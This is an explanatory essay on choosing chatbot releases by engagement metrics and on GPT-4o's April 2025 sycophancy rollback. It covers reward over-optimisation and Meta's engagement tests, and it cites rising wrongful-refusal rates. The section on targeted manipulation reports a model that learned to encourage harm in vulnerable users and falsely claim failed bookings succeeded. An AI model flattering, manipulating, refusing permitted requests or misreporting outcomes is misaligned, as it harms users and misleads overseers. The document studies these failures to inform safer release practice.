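A newer result relates the attainable gain to the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as picking the best of many normally distributed options using M pairwise comparisons. If σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL budget and p the chance that any given response is relevant to a prompt, the gain is at most

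σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Raising K beyond the logarithm of the amount of data gains nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Adding data also has sharply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only about 10%.

A test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square-root curve had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models.

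These results are encouraging for developers with plenty of data, but they cover only one kind of error. More comparisons make a reward model better at predicting which reply people will choose, but they can't correct the choice when people prefer a flattering reply to an honest one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this mismatch between people's labels and what they want. That mismatch is the main problem in live selection, and a bigger test doesn't reduce it.

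### Heavy-tailed errors

A very high score can be weaker evidence of quality than a moderately high one. Suppose true quality and ordinary measurement error both have a standard deviation of 1. A variant that scores 3 above average then has an expected quality about 1.5 above average. Now suppose that 1 variant in 1,000 also has a quirk that adds 6 to its score without helping anyone, such as a bug that makes users repeat their questions. The expected quality of a variant that scores 3 is still about 1.5, because it almost certainly doesn't have the quirk. But a variant that scores 6 has about an 89% chance of having the quirk, so its expected quality is only 0.33.

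In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result about selecting on a score that contains error. They model the score as the true value plus an independent error, and consider only cases that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, and the true value has much thinner tails, the expected true value falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, because large errors account for almost all of the highest scores. If the error has thin enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

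They also show that penalizing KL divergence from the original model doesn't solve the problem in training. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward by giving an extremely high-scoring reply on rare occasions, and this barely increases the divergence.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. For example, scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. That is mildly reassuring for training, but some of their proofs require a reward model's errors to be independent of quality, and they note that this is probably not the case. Live metrics may also behave differently. A few people send a chatbot thousands of messages, and a fault that traps them in a loop could greatly raise the total number of messages.

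One suggested remedy for training is a reward that is bounded or has light tails. A live test can similarly limit how much any one user contributes to the metric. Meta's engagement breadth metric does this by counting each user as either engaged or not in each period, whereas engagement depth adds up all of a user's activity without a limit. A cap doesn't help if the variant slightly misleads everyone, because each user's contribution then looks normal.

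### A three-arm test of a reward for Love reactions

Han and colleagues ran one of the few published A/B/C tests in which the arms differ only in how much weight training gave to user feedback. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The team trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then fine-tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the Love reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each arm of the live test received at least a million prompts.

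| Weight on Love reward | Love reactions in the live test | Helpfulness score offline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A developer choosing by Love reactions alone would release the third version. That version sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even to people who had given no sign of leaving. It learned this from training data in which users often gave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on the Love reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

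The trade-off got worse as the weight rose. The first increase gained about 2.4 percentage points of Love reactions for each point of helpfulness lost, and the second gained about 1.5. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. The team had found that the Love reward model penalised appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. The team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

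Before this training, the Love reward model had looked like an excellent metric. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. But nobody had optimised those versions for Love reactions, so the high correlation doesn't show that the score will remain a good guide to quality when a model is trained to raise it.

The live part of the test reports only Love reactions. These increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone could comfort people or make them more dependent, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

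### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chat model

The longest public record of repeated selection is from Meta's AI characters. Nie and colleagues use human preferences and user behaviour to estimate which changes to the model would increase engagement, train a new model with those changes, and check the result in a live test. Only the last eight of the 15 versions came after the public launch and had a full seven-day A/B test.

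The table gives the change in engagement and the reward model's win rate for those eight. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. The team tracked the win rate separately for prompts from real users and from internal testers.

| Version | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
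| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved on both metrics, four of them with statistically significant gains on both. The paper's summary reports seven, but the seven that improved on one metric were not the same seven that improved on the other. The eight changes in depth compound to a total rise of about 74%. This is only a rough guide, because the product was changing too. For example, version 9 introduced image generation on request, which accounted for a 1.7% rise in breadth.

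Version 12 shows how a metric can fail under repeated selection. Its replies to real users' prompts had a high win rate under the reward model, yet depth fell by a statistically significant 2.9%. On internal prompts, it lost to its predecessor more often than it won. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited the reward model's errors on user traffic. They decided to keep later win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%.

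They report that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts and was one of the most successful. Version 11 was also above 65%. Version 12 differed from both in having a gap of 27 percentage points between its two win rates, compared with 11 points for version 14 and 3 for version 11. The gap therefore looks like a better warning sign than the win rate on user prompts, although one failure is too little evidence to set a threshold for either.

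The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of September's comparisons of recorded conversations but only 57.2% of October's, where guessing would get about 50%. Retraining on October's data raised agreement to 72.1%. A team that kept selecting with the September model would have been relying on a much less accurate measure within weeks.

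#### Side effects and safety

Selection for engagement could plausibly make a model more cheerful and increase its use of emoji, and the paper's discussion reports rises in both. The results table confirms the rise in cheerfulness, with the share of replies with positive sentiment going from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, the last version with a figure. For emoji, the discussion gives a change of 238.5%, with a spike around versions 11 and 12, but the table shows the share of replies with emoji falling from 27.8% in version 1 to 16.7% in version 12. The 238.5% figure is probably a labelling mistake, because it matches the rise in replies containing lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%.

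In a separate experiment, the team removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so using more emoji could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Training can therefore change a trait even when that trait is hidden from the metric.

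The paper reports engagement breadth and depth from the live tests, but no safety outcomes from any of them. For safety, Meta relied on automatic classifiers and red teaming before release, and on filters that blocked unsafe prompts and replies during use. These safeguards may have worked well, but the paper gives no harm rates for successive versions, so nobody outside the company can use it to estimate the correlation between engagement and harm.

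Nie and colleagues argue that the process corrects itself, because later versions repaired faults that earlier ones introduced. Some of their data support this. Wrongful refusals on internal prompts jumped from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, then fell to 14.6% by version 15. But they didn't return to the version 4 level until version 10. On user prompts, wrongful refusals fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4%.

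Other changes didn't reverse. The score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. Programming matters little for a product built around chatting with characters, which may be why nobody fixed the drop. This suggests that the corrections came from people noticing a problem and deciding to work on it, not from the cycle of selection itself. Of the 12 characteristics of replies in the results table, only 4 have a figure for version 15. A slow rise in emotional dependence would not have been corrected in this way unless someone was measuring it.

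The team did become more cautious about thumbs-up ratings. It found that people often give them at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, and rarely in response to a clarifying question. This resembles the goodbye problem with Love reactions, and the team links it to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After version 12, the team used predictions of user behaviour only to help rank candidate replies for supervised training, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

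### Learning which users to mislead

Training on feedback can produce a model that treats most people well and exploits a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model with ordinary safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from other language models simulating users.

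In one setting, people described a temptation such as drug use to a chatbot therapist. The researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of them and encouraged the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, the model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error.

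The obvious safeguards worked only partly:

- Adding standard safety data, even as up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve scores on some safety benchmarks, which could give false reassurance.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead.
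- Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. With 2% gameable users, the scores were indistinguishable from those of the original model.

The simulated users may be more easily exploited than real ones, and in most runs the model could read a fairly direct description of each user's character. A real chatbot has to infer a user's character from the conversation or its memory. The researchers report that the effect persisted when the description no longer called these users gullible, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

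Choosing between a few finished variants is much less likely than training to create behaviour that targets a small group of users, because the developer gets only one result per variant. But if training has already produced a variant that exploits 2% of users, that variant may get slightly better feedback overall and win the live test. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the same source as the training data, where the targeted behaviour is most likely to appear. In their tests on such conversations, language-model graders recognised open encouragement of harm but often missed subtle steering.

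### Harm as a weighted term or as a constraint

The developer can include harm in the selection rule in two main ways. It can subtract a weighted harm score from engagement and pick the variant with the best total, or it can reject every variant above a harm limit and pick the most engaging of the rest. The table compares these rules in the model with ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, assuming the developer measures engagement and harm perfectly.

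| Rule | Gain in engagement (SD) | Expected change in harm (SD) | Chance the winner's harm is more than 1 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most engaging variant | 1.54 | +0.46 | 29% |
| Engagement minus 0.3 × harm | 1.47 | 0 | 16% |
| Most engaging variant with harm no more than 1 SD above average | 1.33 | about 0 | 0% |

Setting the weight on H equal to the correlation removes the average drift and reduces the engagement gain by only 5%. The drift disappears because the combined score E − rH is uncorrelated with H, so choosing a high score doesn't favour harmful variants. But this doesn't protect users from a single bad release, since a large enough gain in engagement can still outweigh any amount of harm. The constraint prevents this but gives up more engagement.

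Measurement error affects the two rules differently. If 90% of the variation in measured harm is noise, the engagement gain under the weighted rule falls from 1.47 to 1.07, but there is still no average drift if the developer sets the weight using the true spread in harm. Under a constraint, some harmful variants pass by luck unless the developer requires the stronger evidence of a non-inferiority test. The developer also has to estimate the correlation from past variants, and underestimating it leaves some drift.

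Shapira and colleagues derive a related correction for training. They look for the model closest to the one ordinary training would produce, provided it agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the original model did. The solution is to add a penalty on agreement to the reward, with a weight just large enough to prevent the increase. The method requires a reliable way to tell when a user's belief is false.

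Han and colleagues used weights and found that trying several values for them effectively limited over-optimisation. For the goodbye problem, however, they suggest a constraint that would count the Love reward only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. A farewell could then earn the reward when the user is leaving, but not when the user is in the middle of a question.

Some companies are starting to automate the choice. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the video and shopping company Kuaishou that proposes changes to its recommendations, analyses the A/B tests and decides what to try next. The system uses both methods. Before a test, it rejects proposals that break a guardrail. After a test, it scores the result as the weighted gains in the target metrics minus a penalty for any guardrail that got worse. The company reports that the value of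 sales rose 4.8% and no guardrail got worse. The system recommends products, but similar automation would let a chatbot developer run many more rounds. Because expected drift grows with every round, an error in the weights that does little damage over five releases could do a lot over fifty.

For most chatbots, it seems best to use a constraint for severe harms such as encouraging self-harm, and weights for milder faults such as excessive praise. As with other guardrails, the constraint should apply to the total change from a fixed older version, so that small losses can't add up.

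### Rotating metrics and keeping some out of selection

A developer might switch metrics from round to round, using thumbs-up clicks for one release and return visits for the next. This reduces the drift in a given harm only if the metrics have different flaws. If flattery raises just one of three metrics, using each a third of the time lowers the expected drift over ten rounds from 4.6 standard deviations to about 1.5. If flattery raises all three equally, rotation doesn't reduce the drift. Switching also makes it harder to compare progress between rounds, and each new metric can introduce its own problem.

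Rotation is more useful for the data behind a metric. New prompts, newly labelled conversations and retrained reward models make it harder for training to keep exploiting the same errors. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into m stages, each with a new reward model, could add βd log m to the final true score. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and replacing the reward model doesn't recover the gain lost to ordinary noise.

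A held-out metric is one that nobody uses to train, tune or choose variants. For a chatbot, it could be a survey of whether last month's advice turned out well, or experts' ratings of a random sample of conversations. Suppose that engagement correlated at 0.5 with the experts' rating among past variants. If selection raises engagement by 1.54 standard deviations, the rating should rise by about 0.77 standard deviations. If engagement keeps rising over several releases while the rating stays flat or falls, the developer has evidence that engagement is no longer a good guide.

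If the held-out rating reveals a dangerous fault, the developer has to act on it, even though this makes the rating part of the selection process. One solution is to measure the same harm in two ways. An automatic grader can check every variant before release, while people who don't know the grader's verdicts label new conversations every few months. If the harm rate falls according to the grader but not according to the human labels, the developer has probably been selecting for variants that the grader misjudges.

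The team should use the held-out labels to change the selection rule, for example with a stricter limit or a better grader, before using them to rank the current variants. Once the labels have been used to choose a release, the team needs a new set for the next audit.

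## Deciding what to release when the measurements disagree

A variant can pass every offline evaluation, win its live test, and still seem wrong to people who have spent hours talking with it. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update based on the offline evaluations and the live test, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

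### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI says the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' impressions, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

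The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began a full rollback on Monday 28 April.

The New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. According to their article, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

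HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The company released HH despite the team's concerns.

The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on three points:

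- **The warning.** OpenAI describes a vague unease among some testers. If the employees are right about the Slack channel, the experts had named the problem before release, and the company could have tested for it.
- **The cause.** OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may each have contributed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.
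- **The replacement.** OpenAI says it restored an earlier version with more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify this version as GG, from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

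The newspaper's account relies on people's memories of events months earlier, but several employees support its main claims, and OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague. The report about GG also shows how a baseline can drift. If GG already flattered people, comparing HH with it would have understated the total change.

### How separate improvements can add up to a fault

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

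A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores replies by a weighted average of a primary reward and a user-approval reward. Compared with an honest reply, a flattering one scores 1 point lower on the primary reward and 2 points higher on approval. If approval has weight w, the flattering reply's overall advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

Training therefore favours flattery once w exceeds one-third. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.1. The honest reply still wins by 0.1 points after either change alone, but the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points after both.

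OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, and some of the changes didn't involve rewards. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A developer combining three changes can check for such effects by also training three versions that each leave one change out. If the flattery disappears only in the version without the thumbs reward, it probably depends on that reward. The extra training runs cost money, but they give the developer alternatives to release if experts object to the full combination.

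### What the April test lacked

OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. Its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but neither had led to a required pre-release test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

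The A/B test also had no measure that penalized flattering replies. OpenAI says only that the test lacked sufficiently detailed signals of the right kind. Judging by the faults it later described, the company needed to grade a sample of replies from each arm for how often they endorsed a bad plan or encouraged someone's anger, and to follow users for longer to see whether they still valued the advice they had received.

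Test users liked HH even though the public reaction was hostile. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the hostility to OpenAI's most vocal users, who aren't a random sample. Most people may have mildly preferred HH while a minority strongly objected, and an average preference score would then favour HH. The complaints were useful mainly because they supplied examples that anyone could check. For instance, when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential.

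### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
- in some cases, add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback before a launch;
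- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, include tests for sycophancy, and check more thoroughly that models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

The best evidence of change is that OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly in live traffic within four months of the failed update. In its system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI reports that the new default model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o on an offline test for sycophancy. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

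In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum comparing the 3 October version of its default model with the 15 August version. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. OpenAI built its new evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that existing models handled badly, so failure rates on these evaluations are much higher than in ordinary use. For GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI also checked whether regressions were statistically significant and estimated rates of disallowed content on prompts resembling real traffic.

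The October addendum also partly fulfils the promise about communication, since it published safety results for an incremental update, though only after the update had launched. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether expert objections now block launches, because companies rarely announce the variants they decide not to release.

The commitment to long-term satisfaction looks weaker. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI says that return visits show the product is useful, which is often true, but a target like this would still favour a variant like HH. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy has no easy fix and that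 fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models, which better release tests alone wouldn't provide.

GPT-4o itself proved difficult to withdraw. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, and finally retired it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI cited declining traffic, but The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Some users were deeply attached to it, including a man who said it had talked him out of suicide. Withdrawing a model can also hurt users like these, so it is better to catch a fault before release.

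Court filings are less reliable evidence because they consist mostly of allegations. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In October 2026, eight states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable design can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these claims. A New York investigation may reveal more about how OpenAI decides what to release. Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that the state's attorney general has demanded documents on sycophancy and user engagement.

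The use of OpenAI's post in a lawsuit may discourage other companies from explaining their mistakes so openly. That would be a loss, because the two posts are among the most detailed public accounts of a failed model release.

### Copilot's launch rule

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a release process in which a variant has to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant regression in any guardrail metric. Even then, the team delays release if internal testing finds a fault it considers unacceptable.

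In the second round of first-phase live tests, two variants met the numerical criteria. Further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code, so the team kept working. Most of the first-phase variants that fell short had faults of this kind. Most second-phase failures were due to significant drops in accepted suggestions or in the amount of code users kept, so catching both groups required both people and metrics.

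The team did accept one known fault in the second phase. Its final model sometimes repeated the line of code just before the insertion point, which made it fail one of the 19 screening cases. This duplication appeared after the team added more code-completion examples to the training data, and penalties in training reduced but did not eliminate it. In return, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points on the three parts of the code-completion benchmark.

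Code duplication had counted against the two earlier variants, so the team evidently judged how serious the fault was instead of applying a fixed ban. This seems reasonable for a coding tool, because a programmer can usually see a repeated line and dismiss it. Accepting a known failure would not be reasonable in conversations about suicide, where the user may be unable to recognise bad advice. A developer who accepts a known fault should also estimate how often it occurs in real use, and one failed case out of 19 isn't enough to show that.

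The rule also leaves room for judgement about uncertain results. In the live test of the model released at the end of the first phase, dismissed suggestions rose by 16.0%. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −3.1% to +35.1%, so an increase of a third could not be ruled out. The team says it delays release when results are too uncertain to rule out a regression, yet it released this model. The model would have failed a non-inferiority test at any margin below 35%.

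### Three decision rules on the same results

Suppose a chatbot developer wants more users to return each day and has tested three variants against the control. People who tested the variants by hand also gave their opinions.

| | Variant B | Variant C | Variant D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in users returning daily | +4.0% | +2.0% | +1.2% |
| Change in rate of harmful replies (95% interval) | +12% (+4 to +20) | +1% (−7 to +9) | −2% (−10 to +6) |
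| Expert testers | No objection | Object that it praises bad plans | No objection |
| Weighted score (daily return minus 0.1 × harm) | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

A developer who uses the weighted score would release B. With a weight of 0.1, a 1% gain in daily return offsets a 10% rise in harmful replies, a trade few people would accept if it were described to them that way.

If the developer applies guardrails first and limits the upper end of the interval for harm to 10%, B fails. C and D pass, and the developer would release C because it has the larger gain in daily return. If experts can also veto a variant that passes, the developer would release D instead.

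Even with a veto, the developer still needs the guardrail. With only the veto and the weighted score, it would still release B, because the testers didn't notice B's fault. Suppose the control gives 100 harmful replies per 100,000. Testers who read 2,000 replies from each model would expect to see about 2 harmful ones from the control and 2.2 from B. C's fault is much easier to notice. If C praises a bad plan half the time and the control does so a fifth of the time, then in 20 conversations about bad plans with each model, testers would expect to see praise about 10 times from C and 4 from the control.

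Neither the weighted score nor the guardrails account for faults that nobody measures. HH passed OpenAI's evaluations because they didn't measure its fault, and it would have been released under either rule. The guardrail rule also treats all passing variants as equally safe, so C gets no penalty for being slightly more harmful than D. The developer could reduce this problem by using a weighted score to choose among the variants that pass both the guardrails and the experts' review. Here that would make no difference, since only D passes both. If no variant passes, the developer should keep the control.

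### The case for and against an expert veto

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. This is hard to dispute in hindsight, but an AI developer setting a rule for future releases also has to consider how often experts will object to a good variant.

Suppose five experts review variants that pass all the metrics, but some of these variants have a serious fault that nobody measured. Each expert independently objects to half of the faulty variants and 15% of the sound ones. If any one expert can block a release, the panel stops 97% of the faulty variants but also 56% of the sound ones. If blocking takes at least two objections, the panel stops 81% of the faulty variants and 16% of the sound ones.

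Under the two-objection rule, the panel would block about 8 faulty variants and 15 sound ones out of 100. Nearly two-thirds of its vetoes would be mistaken, but the share of released variants with a serious fault would fall from 10% to about 2.4%. The rule is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about twice as much damage as a delay. A serious fault in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would easily do that much damage.

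The calculation assumes that the experts form their opinions separately. If they discuss a variant first, one confident person may persuade the others, and five opinions become little better than one. The developer should therefore collect written opinions before any discussion.

Experts can also all miss the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior had helped turn ChatGPT over several years from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. People who have worked towards a warmer style may not notice when it goes slightly too far. Having such a team didn't keep GG's sycophancy out of the product, although it isn't clear whether the team missed the problem or had no power to stop it. A few specialists also can't represent every user's tastes. OpenAI says that no single default personality can suit 500 million people across different cultures.

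An objection like "it feels off" is hard to act on or apply consistently across releases. The developer can ask whoever objects for a few conversations that show the problem, then write similar prompts and run them through both the variant and the control. To check HH, for example, engineers could have written 200 bad business plans and counted how many each model praised. This would probably have taken a day or two, so a veto needn't cause a long delay.

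The developer shouldn't require experts to back every objection with a measurement, though, because the veto's main advantage is catching faults that are hard to measure. A reasonable compromise is to hold the release for a few days while the experts and engineers look for examples of the fault. If they find none, whoever holds the veto can still block the release, but should explain the decision in writing.

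### Who should hold the veto

The person who decides whether an expert objection blocks a release should not also be responsible for the target metric. When HH came up for release, Turley oversaw the update and treated return rates as an important measure of success. Even a well-meaning person in that position would find it easy to dismiss a vague complaint about the variant with the best return rate.

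Giving the decision to the chief executive doesn't remove the conflict, since chief executives also answer for growth. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally chooses which ChatGPT features go into production. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing, and that the company replaced months of tests with a one-week evaluation. These allegations concern GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, not the April 2025 update. If they are true, experts could not effectively veto a launch when a deadline was close.

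Georgetown Law (2025) recommends that companies separate decisions about model safety from revenue optimisation, make named executives responsible for sycophancy, and publish their approval process along with a record of who authorised each release. It also suggests tying the performance reviews of staff and leaders to safety outcomes as well as growth.

These proposals are sensible, but a person judged only on safety has the opposite bias. They have good reason to block too much, because people are more likely to notice a bad release than a useful improvement that arrives a month late. Setting a deadline for each decision would limit this, as would having people outside the safety and product teams review vetoes every year.

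The most workable arrangement may be to give the veto to a senior person outside the product team and send the experts' opinions directly to that person. The chief executive could overrule a veto, but only in writing and under their own name. This wouldn't prevent every bad decision, but it would make it difficult to claim later that the warning was vague or that nobody in particular had made the choice.

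Experts should be able to veto a variant but not to approve one that has failed a guardrail. Otherwise, a team with a popular variant would have an incentive to find an expert willing to excuse the variant's harm rate.

### Fixing the rule before the results arrive

Someone who can adjust the decision rule after seeing the results can often justify whichever variant they already prefer. In the example with three variants, a weight of 0.1 on harm selects B, 0.2 selects C and 0.3 selects D. Under the guardrail rule without a veto, the developer would release B with a margin of 25%, C with 10%, D with 8% and none of them with 5%. None of these figures is obviously absurd, so an outsider reading the report would have little reason to suspect that anyone had chosen the rule to fit the result.

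Before the live test starts, the developer should therefore write down the target metric, the guardrails and their margins, any weights, and the number of expert objections that blocks a release. It should also state what happens when the checks conflict. OpenAI seems to have had no such rule in April 2025, since it describes deciding whether to hold back the update after it had both the positive results and the testers' doubts. Its later commitment to block launches on qualitative evidence is an improvement, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

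The Copilot team chooses its target metrics before each experiment, so it can't declare success on whichever metric happened to improve. But it doesn't publish how far its guardrail metrics may worsen or what it counts as an unacceptable fault, so readers can't tell whether it would have accepted a 16% rise in dismissals in a variant it liked less.

No written rule will anticipate everything. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on a test for hateful content, where higher is better. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Blocking the release over these replies would have been wrong. But people tend to investigate disappointing scores more carefully than pleasing ones, so correcting only the errors that hurt a favoured variant would introduce a bias. It is fairer to correct the grading instructions and then regrade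 every variant and the control.

For other changes, the developer could let itself tighten the rule at any time but loosen it only from the next release onwards. If the team discovers a new kind of harm halfway through a test, it can add a guardrail immediately, but it can't widen a margin because a promising variant has just missed it. This will sometimes delay a good variant for a poor reason, but a delay is usually easier to fix than a harmful release.

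The developer should also record every expert objection and its outcome, to learn over time whose judgement to trust. When the developer overrules an objection and releases the variant, later use may show who was right. A blocked variant is never used, so to check whether the objection was justified, the developer could ask outside raters to compare the variant's replies with the control's, without telling them which model wrote which.
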